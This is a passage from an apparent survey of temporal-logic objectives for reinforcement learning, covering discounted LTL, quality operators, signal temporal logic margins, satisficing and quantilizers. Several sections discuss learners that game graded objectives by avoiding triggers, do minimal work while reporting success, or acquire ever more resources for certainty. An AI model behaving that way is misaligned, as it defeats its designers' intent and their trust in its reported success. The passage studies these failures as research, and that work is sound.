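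Ordering the formulas can also work better than joining them with "and". In the version of the warehouse where robots can jam in the aisles, a robot cannot keep visiting both the panel and a5, so even one that never returns to the panel is optimal for GF check ∧ GF far. If GF check comes first in the order, the robot must still keep returning to the panel forever. Without jams, the ordered list requires the robot to keep visiting both places, but its visits to a5 can become ever rarer.

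Bloem and colleagues built their 2009 paper on the idea that one correct system can be better than another. They consider a controller that shares a resource between clients, must eventually grant every request and must never give two grants at once. A controller that grants each client in turn, whether or not anyone has asked, satisfies these requirements but is probably not what the designer wanted. The designer could add a clause that forbids a second grant before a new request. Bloem and colleagues argue that such clauses are easy to forget and hard to get right, and often make the specification impossible to satisfy. They prefer to keep the specification simple and score the controllers that satisfy it.

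If the score rewards every step without a grant, a controller that grants once every k steps earns 1 − 1/k on average. It can earn the full reward of 1 only by making grants ever rarer, for example by granting only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Bloem and colleagues therefore warn against asking for something to happen as rarely as possible when the formula also requires it to keep happening. They suggest penalizing only grants given when no request is pending. This removes the reason to delay, but a slow controller can still get the full score.

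Rewarding speed alone is not enough either, because a controller that grants at every step is as fast as one that grants only on request. For a single client, the controller that grants exactly when a request arrives is best on both measures, whichever the designer ranks first, and this is probably the intended behaviour.

When two clients make requests at the same time, the designer has to choose which takes priority. Bloem and colleagues score each client's service separately and compare the scores in order of priority. If client 1 comes first, a controller that scores 1 for client 1 and 1/2 for client 2 beats one with the scores reversed. When the scores are averages of whole-number rewards, they show that a single weighted sum can replace this ordering. The weight on the more important reward must be the square of the number of states, times the largest value of the other reward, plus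 1. In a game with 11 states and rewards of 0 or 1, that is 122. This replacement applies when the formula only forbids things. When the formula also requires something to keep happening, the best controller may again need unlimited memory, although a finite one can come as close to its score as the designer likes.

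## Logics that grade how well a formula is satisfied

The methods in the previous section classify each run as satisfying the formula or not, and rank the satisfying policies by a separate cost or reward. A graded logic gives every run a number for how well it satisfies the formula, and the learner maximizes the expected value of this number. In discounted logics, a run gets a higher value for satisfying the formula sooner. With quality operators, the designer can specify that one way of satisfying the formula is better than another. In signal temporal logic, the number is a margin, such as the distance a robot keeps from a forbidden area.

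### Discounting in time

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, point out that a system can satisfy "every request eventually gets a response" by responding at once or after a long wait, though a designer would value the two differently. Their logic therefore adds temporal operators whose value falls as the wait grows. The designer sets how fast it falls by choosing a discounting function η, which must strictly decrease and tend to 0, such as η(i) = λ^i with λ between 0 and 1, or η(i) = 1/(i + 1).

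A label is worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The other values follow from these rules:

- "Not φ" is worth 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ or ψ" is worth the higher of the two values, and "φ and ψ" the lower.
- Discounted F φ is worth the highest value, over all steps i, of η(i) times the value of φ at step i.
- Discounted G φ is worth 1 minus the value of discounted F(not φ).

With η(i) = λ^i, F p has value λ^n if p first holds at step n, and G p has value 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n. If λ is 0.99, a delivery at step 10 scores 0.90 and one at step 100 scores 0.37. For "never enter the forbidden area", a robot that first enters at step 10 scores 0.10 and one that first enters at step 100 scores 0.63, while ordinary LTL assigns both 0.

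Alur and colleagues use a variant in which every temporal operator, including "next", has a discount factor below 1. Almagor and colleagues keep the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones, so a designer can discount F and leave G undiscounted. Whether G is discounted matters for tasks that never end. In the warehouse, a robot that starts at the panel and repeats a loop of L steps scores 1 − λ + λ^L for GF check if both operators have the same λ, because the value is lowest at the first step after the robot leaves the panel. If only F is discounted, the robot scores λ^(L−1). The table uses λ = 0.99.

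| Policy | Aisles inspected per 100 steps | Discount on G and F | Discount on F only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Step into a1 and straight back | 50 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Fading visitor | 0 (in the limit) | 0.919 | 0 |
| Tour | 90 | 0.914 | 0.914 |

Both versions favour the two-step loops, as discounted rewards did. With a discount on both operators, the fading visitor also ranks above the tour, because its early gaps are short and the discount on G makes the later, longer gaps almost irrelevant. With an ordinary G, the fading visitor gets 0, because G takes the lowest value over the whole run and the gaps grow without limit.

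In the related geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, operators expire at random, surviving each step with probability μ. F p succeeds if p occurs before the operator expires, and G p succeeds if p holds until the operator expires. If p first holds at step n, F p succeeds with probability μ^n, the same value as in discounted LTL. The two logics differ when a formula joins several requirements with "and". Geometric LTL multiplies their probabilities because separate operators expire independently, whereas discounted LTL takes the lowest value.

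Because operators expire at random, a small risk at each step no longer drives the score to zero. A robot with a 0.1% risk of leaving a good state at each step has probability 0 of satisfying the LTL formula for staying there forever, but about 0.99 of satisfying the geometric LTL version if μ is 0.9. Littman and colleagues note that the resulting policies tend to satisfy formulas quickly, since this leaves less time for an operator to expire.

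One of their test grids also contains a minimal behaviour that the designer might not have expected. The formula requires the robot to reach a red cell without touching blue, then go on to a green cell. A partial wall of blue cells separates red from green. The optimal path goes around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ends at the red cell and faster satisfaction is worth more.

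Alur and colleagues criticize geometric LTL as unclear when operators are nested. For example, in "always, every request gets a grant", the construction starts a new check only after the previous one has finished, so a second request that arrives during a check is not checked separately.

### Memory and learnability

Graded logics can also give nonzero values to formulas that no run can satisfy. Suppose a designer writes F delivered ∧ G inside, but the customer is outside. Under LTL, every policy scores 0. Under discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, a robot that leaves the building and delivers at step n scores the lower of 0.99^n and 1 − 0.99^n. Delivering at step 10 scores 0.10, and delivering at step 200 scores 0.13. The highest score, about 0.5, comes from staying inside for about 69 steps and then delivering.

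The 69-step wait comes from solving λ^n = 1/2, so it depends only on λ. With λ = 0.999, the robot would wait about 693 steps. A designer would probably rather know that the two requirements conflict.

Such a robot has to count its steps, so it needs more memory as λ approaches 1. Alur and colleagues prove that no finite memory is enough for some formulas with more than one discount factor. In their example, the robot starts in a waiting room and leaves at a random time. It then enters a middle room, where p₁ holds, and can move on to a final room, where p₂ holds, whenever it chooses. The formula is F G p₁ ∧ F p₂, where the outer F in F G p₁ has the discount factor λ₁ and the other operators have a higher one, λ₂. If the robot waits k₀ steps and stays k₁ steps in the middle room, its value is the lower of

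λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁) and λ₂^(k₀ + k₁).

A longer stay raises one number and lowers the other, and the stay that balances them grows with k₀. With λ₁ = 0.98 and λ₂ = 0.99, the robot should stay about 69 steps after a wait of 1 step, 132 after a wait of 100 and 214 after a wait of 200. Since the wait can be arbitrarily long, the best policy needs an unbounded counter. A finite-memory policy can still come arbitrarily close to the best value.

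If all the operators share one discount factor, finite memory is enough. Alur and colleagues prove this by building a reward machine, an automaton that pays a reward at each transition, whose discounted total equals the value of the formula on every run. They build it up from the parts of the formula:

1. For a label, the machine pays 1 − λ at every step if the label holds at the start, and otherwise nothing. The discounted total is then 1 or 0.
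2. For "not φ", it pays (1 − λ) − c wherever the machine for φ pays c.
3. For "next φ", it pays nothing for one step and then starts the machine for φ.
4. For "φ or ψ", it runs both machines side by side and pays out the higher total. After n steps, neither machine can earn more than λ^n in the future, so once one is ahead by that much, the construction drops the other.
5. F φ means "φ now, or at the next step, or at the step after that" and so on, so the construction treats it as a long "or".

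For F p, the machine can give zero reward until p holds and a reward of 1 − λ at every step afterwards, which amounts to rewarding every accepting state. This is why discounted LTL and plain discounting give a delivery at step n the same value. The machine for GF check tracks the worst wait instead of counting visits.

A learner can also come close to the best value of any discounted formula from a limited number of samples, without knowing the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues proved that this is impossible for almost every LTL formula. Discounting helps because events after step T can change the value by at most ε if T is at least log ε / log λ, where λ is the highest discount factor in the formula. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, 459 steps are enough. The learner in the proof plans only for the first T steps, remembers every label it has seen and gets the formula's value as a reward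 at the end. With a single label, there are up to 2^459 possible histories, so the proof shows that learning is possible but does not give a practical method.

The guarantee depends on ignoring the distant future. With λ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to enter the forbidden area at step 1,000 still gets a value of 0.99996 for never entering it.

### Quality operators

Discounting cannot express that a grant is better than a denial, or that cleaning a spill is better than reporting it. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman had introduced the logic LTL[F] for such preferences, where F is a set of functions that combine values between 0 and 1, not the "eventually" operator. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) describes two particularly useful functions. The operator ∇_λ multiplies the value of a formula by λ, and φ ⊕_λ ψ is a weighted average, with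 weight λ on φ and 1 − λ on ψ.

In one of their examples, every request should get an immediate grant that lasts for two steps:

G(request → (grant ⊕_{2/3} X grant)).

If this always happens, the value is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. If the grants come immediately but last only one step, the value is 2/3, and if they come one step late, it is 1/3.

Earlier, a robot could satisfy F cleaned ∨ F reported by always reporting spills and never cleaning them. With a quality operator, the designer can write

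F cleaned ∨ ∇_{1/2} F reported.

Cleaning is now worth 1 and reporting without cleaning is worth 1/2. Suppose cleaning succeeds 40% of the time and a robot can still report after a failed attempt. A robot that reports without trying to clean gets 0.5, and one that tries to clean and never reports gets 0.4 on average. A robot that tries to clean and reports only if it fails averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the intended behaviour is best. A robot with time for only one of the two should try to clean only if its chance of success is above 1/2, so the factor also determines how much risk the robot takes.

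Almagor and Kupferman show this trade-off with a controller that writes data to a disk. It must decide whether to close the connection before it knows whether more data will arrive. Closing early has value 1 if no more data arrives and 0 if more arrives, because that data is lost. Closing one step later has value 1 if more data arrives and 1/2 if not. If the probability of more data is p, the expected value is 1 − p for closing early and (1 + p)/2 for closing late, so closing early has the higher expected value for every p below 1/3. At p = 0.2, closing early has an expected value of 0.8 and closing late 0.6, although closing early loses data in a fifth of the runs and closing late never does.

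To rule this out, a designer can require a value of at least t with probability 1 and maximize the expected value among the systems that meet this requirement. With t = 1/2, only closing late meets the requirement.

A formula of length n in this logic has at most 2^n possible values. Almagor and Kupferman build an automaton for each value, and prove that there is always a finite-state system that reaches the highest expected value. Finding such a system takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, the same as for ordinary LTL. Because there are only finitely many values, many different behaviours must have the same one. For example, every system that always grants immediately for one step gets 2/3, no matter what else it does.

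*Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) explains that quality functions cannot replace discounting, because they apply to the value of a formula at a given state, regardless of how far in the future that state is. A quality operator can still distinguish the tour from the shuttle, since GF check ⊕_{1/2} GF far gives the shuttle 1/2 and the tour 1. In the version of the warehouse where robots jam in the aisles, this formula still gives the shuttle 1/2, whereas GF check ∧ GF far gave every policy 0. But in the original warehouse, it also gives 1 to a robot that shuttles for a year between tours and to one that tours ever more rarely.

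Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, combine discounting with quality operators. They use an equal average to express a 50-50 trade-off between making one event happen soon and avoiding another for as long as possible. In the example with the customer outside, such an average brings the tie back. If the robot delivers at step n, the value is

(0.99^n + 1 − 0.99^n) / 2 = 1/2,

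whatever n is, and a robot that never delivers also gets 1/2. With any other weights, the best plan is either to deliver at once or never to deliver. The plan of waiting 69 steps therefore came from the rule that "and" takes the lower value, which most designers would consider a technical detail.

The combination is also harder to compute with. Almagor and colleagues prove that adding averages to discounted LTL makes some verification problems undecidable, meaning that no program can solve them in every case. Nakagawa and Hasuo show that there may be no best run, so their algorithm looks for a run whose value is within a chosen distance of the highest value that runs can approach.

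### Margins in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued signals, such as position or temperature. Its basic conditions have the form μ(x) ≥ 0, and its operators usually have time limits, such as "within 30 steps". Fainekos and Pappas, and Donzé and Maler, developed a score called robustness for formulas of this kind. A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula, and the size of the score reflects how strongly the signal satisfies or violates it, as *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) summarizes.

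*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) gives the full definition of the score. The condition μ(x) ≥ 0 has the score μ(x), and "not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the lower of its two parts' scores, and "or" takes the higher. F takes the highest score in its time window, and G takes the lowest.

A task from Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, shows which behaviour these rules favour. The task concerns a position x on a line, and has three parts:

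- Sequence: x must rise above 3 and later fall below −3.
- Safety: x must always stay between −6 and 6.
- Return: after each visit to either target region, x must be back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps.

Suppose a robot goes to 4.5, back to 0, on to −4.5 and back to 0, making each return in time. It passes the edge of each target region by 1.5, stays at least 1.5 away from the safety limits and returns with a margin of 2. Its score is the smallest of these margins, 1.5. No other behaviour scores higher, because turning back earlier would take the robot less far into the target regions and going further would bring it closer to the safety limits.

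Margins therefore distinguish runs that a Boolean objective scores equally, since turning at 3.1 or 5.9 also satisfies the formula. This is useful if the measurements are noisy. However, the score depends only on the point in the run with the smallest margin. After each visit, the robot can stop anywhere within 0.5 of the centre and still score 1.5, even if the designer wanted it to return exactly to 0.

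### When grading favours avoiding the task

All three kinds of logic can rank behaviour that the designer did not want above the intended behaviour, where LTL ranks the two equally. One example is the formula G(act → F reset), which requires a reset after each act. Under LTL, a robot that never triggers "act" ties with one that triggers it and then resets.

Suppose G and F both have the discount factor λ = 0.99. If the robot never triggers "act", the value is 1. If it triggers "act" once, at step 5, and resets 10 steps later, F reset is worth 0.99^10 = 0.904 at step 5, and the whole formula is worth

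1 − 0.99^5 × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 0.909.

The robot that does what the designer intended now ranks strictly below the one that avoids the situation. Geometric LTL has the same effect, because every wait for a reset carries some risk that F will expire, and a robot that never triggers "act" avoids that risk.

Discounting G can even give a violation a higher value than a success. If the robot triggers "act" at step 239 and never resets, the value is 1 − 0.99^239 ≈ 0.909, just above that of the robot that reset after 10 steps. If it triggers "act" at step 500 instead, the value is 0.993. With an ordinary G and a discounted F, a robot that triggers "act" and never resets gets 0, but one that avoids "act" still gets 1 and one that resets after 10 steps gets 0.904.

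The same formula has a similar problem when it is scored by margin. The score of "if act, then F reset" is the larger of the margin by which the robot avoids the trigger and the margin of its response. A robot that always stays at least 5 units away from the trigger region scores at least 5. A robot that enters the region and then responds with a margin of 2 scores at most 2, because its margin for avoiding the trigger is zero or negative while it is inside.

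The return requirement in Bozkurt and colleagues' task works in the same way. On this requirement alone, a robot that stands still at 0 scores 3, its distance from the nearer target region. A robot that visits a target region scores at most 2, the largest margin with which it can return. In the full task, standing still scores −3 because it fails the sequence requirement by 3. The return requirement is therefore safe to use only because the sequence requirement forces the robot to visit the target regions.

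*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) presents a vacuity check for signals, which tests whether the condition ever occurs. The robot that stays 5 units away would fail this check despite its high score.

A designer can also lower the value of avoiding the condition. Almagor and colleagues had already suggested that cases with no request may deserve a value of their own. Almagor and Kupferman do this by adding the clause

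¬(∇_{3/4} G ¬request)

to the specification of a scheduler. If no request ever comes, the clause is worth 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and since "and" takes the lower value, so is the whole formula at most. If a request comes, the clause is worth 1 and has no effect.

If "act" replaced "request" in this clause, the robot that resets after 10 steps (0.909) would rank above the one that never acts (1/4). The best policy would then be to trigger "act" once, reset as quickly as possible and never trigger it again. The designer would have removed one minimal behaviour but would still have to decide whether this new one is acceptable.

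Grading sometimes leaves the tie in place. In Bacchiani's FrozenLake task, both paths reach the goal in eight moves, but only one goes through "act" and "reset". With λ = 0.99 on every operator, F goal is worth 0.99^8 = 0.923 on both paths. The reset clause is worth more than this on either path, because the reset comes before the goal. Since "and" takes the lower value, both paths get 0.923, and the learner still has no reason to prefer one over the other.

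### Graded formulas as training rewards

Most researchers who train with graded formulas do so because a graded score can show a learner that it is getting closer before its first success.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a graded version of LTL on finite runs, in which labels can take any value from 0 to 1. For a cart that must balance a pole, for example, the label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole tilts to the largest allowed angle. The paper's software builds a monitor that updates the formula's value at every step and gives it to the learner as a reward. Once a run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed penalty, or nothing, for the rest of the run.

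They compared these graded rewards with Boolean monitors and with each environment's original handwritten rewards. They measured how much of the task the learner completed, averaged over training, using a score hidden from the learner. The table shows the results for six of their 12 environments.

| Environment | Handwritten reward | Boolean monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
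| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitor did better than the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, though in several by less than two percentage points. The handwritten reward was the best of the three in nine environments. According to Adalat and Belardinelli, the size of the gain from grading depends entirely on how well the designer can define the graded labels. In small grids, they often found Boolean labels simpler, because the straight-line distance to a goal ignores obstacles and can draw the learner to the wrong places. The designer therefore still has to do the work of reward design when defining the labels.

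The hidden score is a better test than the reward, but it may not detect unwanted ways of satisfying a formula. For the cart and pole, it is the average of the two labels in the formula, one for balance and one for the cart's position. A behaviour that exploits a flaw in these labels would raise both the reward and the hidden score.

Margins in STL are harder to use as step-by-step rewards, because they depend on the whole run. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, argue that the current margin of a formula covering a whole episode is a poor predictor of whether the run will satisfy it. They therefore use margins only for short-term formulas, which signal events to a reward machine that the designer writes. Some of these formulas detect when the learner is stuck in unproductive behaviour, which ends the episode.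 The designer must anticipate this behaviour to write a formula for it.

Meng and colleagues aim to maximize the probability of satisfaction and use margins only to help the learner do so. For "reach A and reach B within 160 steps", their system first picks specific times, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B. It then rewards the learner for approaching the current target, reaching it and respecting the constraints, and adds the margin of the whole formula at the last step. On a range of tasks with five simulated robots, its success rate was on average 31.6% higher than that of the best earlier method. The method does not cover formulas that nest F inside G, so it could not handle G(act → F reset).

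Bozkurt and colleagues choose not to maximize the expected margin, because a policy can raise it with very high margins in a few runs while violating the formula in many others. Suppose a steady policy always satisfies the formula with a margin of 1. A risky policy has a margin of 10 in 30% of runs and violates the formula with a margin of −1 in the other 70%. The expected margin is 1 for the steady policy and 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 for the risky one.

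Their method instead treats each measurement as noisy and maximizes the probability that the noisy run satisfies the formula. In their worked example, a margin of 0 on a basic condition means a 50% chance of satisfying it, and a margin of 0.5 or more means certainty. Raising a margin above 0.5 therefore doesn't increase the probability, so the learner gains nothing by taking risks for very high margins or staying as far as possible from a trigger. In simulation, the learned policies satisfied the formulas more often than policies trained on margins, and also had higher margins.

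Even so, the method gives a small advantage to runs that never trigger a condition. It rewards each step in proportion to the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state, and the automaton is not in one while a response is pending. In the worked example, a 20% chance that a response is pending lowers the reward from 0.1 to 0.08. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it earns the highest possible return of 1, but a run earns that return only if it gets the full reward at every step, so having to wait for a response lowers the return.

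## Whether indifference is a safeguard or a loophole

A yes-or-no objective gives the intended behaviour the same score as lesser ones that also satisfy the task, whereas a graded objective can score avoiding a task higher than doing it. Some researchers favour the yes-or-no objective because it leaves room for other aims, does not reward overdoing a task, and permits many policies, which they consider useful. Critics reply that it also lets a learner do very little and still report success.

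### Room for other aims

Voloshin and colleagues defend their ordered objective by arguing that it keeps the task separate from the designer's preferences. A designer can replace an energy cost with a time cost without changing the task.

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) agree that a specification should ideally express what a system does, not how. They argue that a designer who has to spell out the exact behaviour in every situation might as well write the program directly.

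However, even if the designer has no second aim, something else determines the behaviour that the specification leaves open. In one example, a system must grant every request from two clients, but never grant both at once. The designer assumes that the two requests never arrive together and writes the specification as "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". If both requests ever do arrive together, the assumption is false and the whole formula is true, whatever the system does afterwards. A synthesis tool that also looks for the smallest circuit may therefore build a system that ignores every later request. The designer wanted a small circuit, but did not intend that preference to decide how the system treats clients.

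Bloem and colleagues trace this to the payoffs that the formula implies. The payoff is 0 when the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, and 1 in the other three cases. If the payoff is instead 2 whenever the guarantee holds, the system has a reason to keep serving clients after the assumption has failed. The designer must add this preference, because the original formula does not contain it.

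The argument from freedom therefore supports an objective with an explicit cost, like that of Voloshin and colleagues. It gives little support to training on satisfaction probability alone, where the discount factor or the order of early successes has the same role as the circuit size.

### Nothing to gain by pushing further

Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward for each arrival at the panel. It always gains from more arrivals, so in a richer environment it might gain by locking staff out of its path. A robot that maximizes the probability of GF check already scores 1 without doing this. Its objective saturates, meaning no further effort can raise the score.

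Graded scores lack this property, and in the previous section they ranked a risky policy with wide margins above one that always succeeded. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) translates structured task descriptions into a graded score that is at most 0 on any run that violates the task. If no run can score more than 10, a policy's satisfaction probability is at least its expected score divided by 10. This bound can be loose, since it guarantees only 10% for a policy that always satisfies the task with a score of 1.

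In *R2L*, Farhi (2025) applies the yes-or-no idea to ordinary rewards by having the learner maximize the probability that its total return reaches a threshold. The method augments each state with the return the learner still needs. When this reaches zero, the learner gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends, so return beyond the threshold adds nothing.

Farhi's main example is a journey with a time budget. Suppose one road always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 20 minutes on 80% of days and 45 minutes on the rest, or 25 minutes on average. With a budget of 35 minutes, the probability of arriving on time is 1 on the first road and 0.8 on the second, so the learner takes the road that is slower on average. Tightening the budget to 25 minutes brings back the risk of failure, because the learner takes the second road and is late on one day in five. If the budget is loosened to 50 minutes,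 both roads are always fast enough and the learner is again indifferent between them. Farhi describes this trade-off as the price of reliability.

### Satisficing and the search for certainty

Objectives with a threshold resemble satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough, but the two can differ in how they treat risk. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level, such as 9 paperclips. Suppose the agent can have either 20 paperclips for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none. Both have an expected value above 9, so the agent is content with either.

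A commenter on the post describes a different agent, which values an outcome at 1 if it exceeds the target and at 0 otherwise. This agent is an ordinary maximizer, so it always takes the certain option, which it scores at 1, over the gamble, which it scores at 0.9. A learner that maximizes satisfaction probability works the same way. Exceeding the target by a wider margin does not raise its score, but any reduction in the chance of failure does.

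Whether this causes trouble depends on whether the learner can reach certainty. The robot that walks between an office and a coffee room forever can succeed with probability 1, so no additional resource can improve its chances. The computer that has to send a packet past a hacker cannot reach certainty, because its best route succeeds with probability 1 − p.

Suppose the failure risk p is 1% and the sender can buy protective relays, each of which halves that risk. Its score rises from 0.99 to 0.995 with one relay and 0.9975 with two, so a maximizer buys every relay it can get. If the supply is unlimited, no policy is optimal, because one more relay would always raise the score. Making cost a secondary objective does not stop the buying, because reliability still comes first.

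The forum post *A Little Puzzle about Termination* discusses a version of this problem in which the agent has already reached its goal but can never be fully certain that it has. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

This argument applies only to some temporal-logic tasks. In the standard setting, the learner observes the labels directly. F delivered stays true after the first delivery, so checking the doorstep again cannot raise its probability. If the robot has only an unreliable camera, checking again and possibly making a second delivery can raise the probability, so the robot has a reason to continue. A deadline such as "deliver within 100 steps" removes that reason once it passes, because nothing the robot does afterwards can change the outcome.

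Another remedy is to require a probability of at least, say, 0.995 instead of the maximum. The sender then needs only one relay. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the agent would never be certain it had reached the required probability either, so it might start checking that instead. The designer can avoid this regress by having the agent use its current estimate of the probability, without requiring certainty about the estimate.

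Armstrong's harder objection is that an agent can easily meet a modest target by turning itself into a maximizer or, as commenters add, by building one. In the packet example, buying a thousand relays also meets the 0.995 target. Lowering the target removes the agent's reason to exceed it but doesn't discourage the agent from doing so. Several commenters conclude, like the critics of temporal-logic objectives, that an agent with many acceptable options needs a tie-breaker.

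The designer also has to choose the threshold. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recommends satisficing for systems that are accountable for poor performance, partly because complete information is rare. It adds that thresholds may have to change when conditions change or when earlier failures show that the standard was wrong.

### Choosing from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a tie-breaker for good-enough options, in a 2016 paper. According to MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, the designer chooses a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. A 0.1-quantilizer sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best 10% of this distribution.

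A 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to take any action as the base distribution is, so its expected harm is at most ten times as large. If people take a dangerous shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100, while a maximizer might always take it. An agent with a modest target might still build a maximizer, but MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do so if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution.

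Quantilizers need a rule for ties, which matters a great deal when the utility is a satisfaction probability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines them so that options tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to the base distribution. Suppose people who did the warehouse job by hand made the tour 80% of the time, shuttled 15% of the time, and wandered off for good 5% of the time. The tour and the shuttle both satisfy GF check with probability 1. Together they make up 95% of the base distribution, so the cut-off falls among the tied options. The quantilizer then chooses the tour with probability 0.8/0.95, or 84%, and the shuttle with probability 16%.

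Under this rule, the quantilizer copies what people did when they succeeded. The result is the same for every cut-off up to 95%, since the objective gives all the tied options the same score. Indifference works as a safeguard here because the designer has a trustworthy source for everything the formula leaves out.

A near-tie changes the result. If the tour succeeds with probability 0.999 and the shuttle with 0.9999, the shuttle ranks first and fills the best 10% by itself, so a 0.1-quantilizer always shuttles. A 0.5-quantilizer shuttles 30% of the time and tours the other 70%. The bound on harm does not help much, because shuttling was already fairly common in the base distribution.

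*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a quantilizer's trusted distribution would come from and how a designer could choose the acceptable level of risk. Raising that level seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer also has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The bound suggests why. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each step of a ten-step route separately, each choice can make a rare action ten times as likely, so the whole route can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. A commenter on an article by Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

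*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also avoids full maximization. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q < 0 is the action's value and β is finite. With β = 2, actions worth −1 and −2 get probabilities of 80% and 20%. Actions with equal values get equal probabilities, so the choice between them is random.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the designer chooses an acceptable set for the expected total of one or more measures. The agent then uses performance and safety criteria to select among the ways of reaching this set. If the designer asked for an average of 8 to 12 panel visits per 100 steps, the tour, with 10, would qualify and the shuttle, with 50, would not. But a robot that shuttles forever with probability 0.2 and otherwise never returns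 also averages 10 visits, so it would qualify too. The other criteria would have to exclude this policy, which is worse than the plain shuttle.

### Many permitted policies

A large optimal set has practical uses. If a fallen box blocks an aisle, a robot with several permitted routes can take another one without replanning. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) builds controllers for this purpose, called multi-strategies, which can allow several actions in a state where an ordinary controller fixes one. A multi-strategy is sound if every way of choosing among the allowed actions satisfies the specification. The aim is to allow as many actions as possible while remaining sound.

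A shield applies the same idea during learning. It blocks actions that would endanger the specification and leaves the learner free to pursue its own reward with the rest. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) covers tasks beyond ordinary safety rules, such as recharging periodically or visiting a region within a time limit. It combines model-free learning with control barrier functions, which restrict the robot's moves so that it can still complete these tasks. The robot therefore satisfies the task constraints during training as well as afterwards.

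Soundness concerns whole policies, so permitting many individual actions can exclude the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose a controller for GF check in the original warehouse, which has 22 possible moves, can see only the robot's current cell. To permit the clockwise tour, it must permit the move from each aisle cell to the next. It must then forbid the eight opposite moves between aisle cells, because otherwise the robot could move back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever.

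The controller can satisfy the formula by forbidding only two moves, those from the panel into a1 and a9. The robot can then only shuttle. Forbidding any of three other pairs of moves, such as a1 to a2 and a9 to a8, also works, but none of these permits a tour. If the designer measures permissiveness by the number of forbidden moves, and counts moves in cells the robot can no longer reach as permitted, the most permissive controllers all exclude the intended behaviour.

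A controller with memory can do better by allowing every move until the robot has just enough time left to return to the panel within 20 steps of its last visit, and then sending it there. This permits the shuttle and the tour in both directions, and excludes the fading visitor. The learner's own reward then determines which of the permitted policies it adopts. If that reward favours short trips, the robot shuttles. A shield is therefore a good safeguard against violating the formula, but not against minimal compliance.

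### The case for a loophole

Critics argue that the loophole comes from combining an indifferent objective with a tie-breaker that favours the least effort. If a learner picked a satisfying policy without any bias, the result would often be mediocre but not minimal, as with the robot that moves at random. Actual tie-breakers are biased towards little work because exploration finds short behaviours first, discounting at every step favours them, and long behaviours have more chances to fail.

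Reporting that a policy satisfies its formula does not show which behaviour the learner chose. Bacchiani writes that such a policy "has passed a test, not an assurance argument". He compares the problem to software testing, where a test suite that passes both a program and a copy with one altered line has not shown that the line matters. Likewise, a satisfaction probability of 1 does not show that each clause of the formula affected the policy. The choice also does not count as reward hacking under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, because the objective never ranks the worse policy strictly higher.

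Defenders can reply that this indifference is ordinary underspecification. Every objective leaves some choices open, and one that left none open would amount to a complete program. In the warehouse, even the reward for first entries into aisles, which selects the tour, gives the clockwise and anticlockwise tours the same value.

The reply is correct that every objective allows ties, but the two tours are equally useful to the designer, while the policies that tie for GF check differ greatly in usefulness. The general fact does not justify this particular tie, but it does mean that the critics cannot object to indifference in general. They have to point to a difference that matters to the designer.

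### Fires and requests

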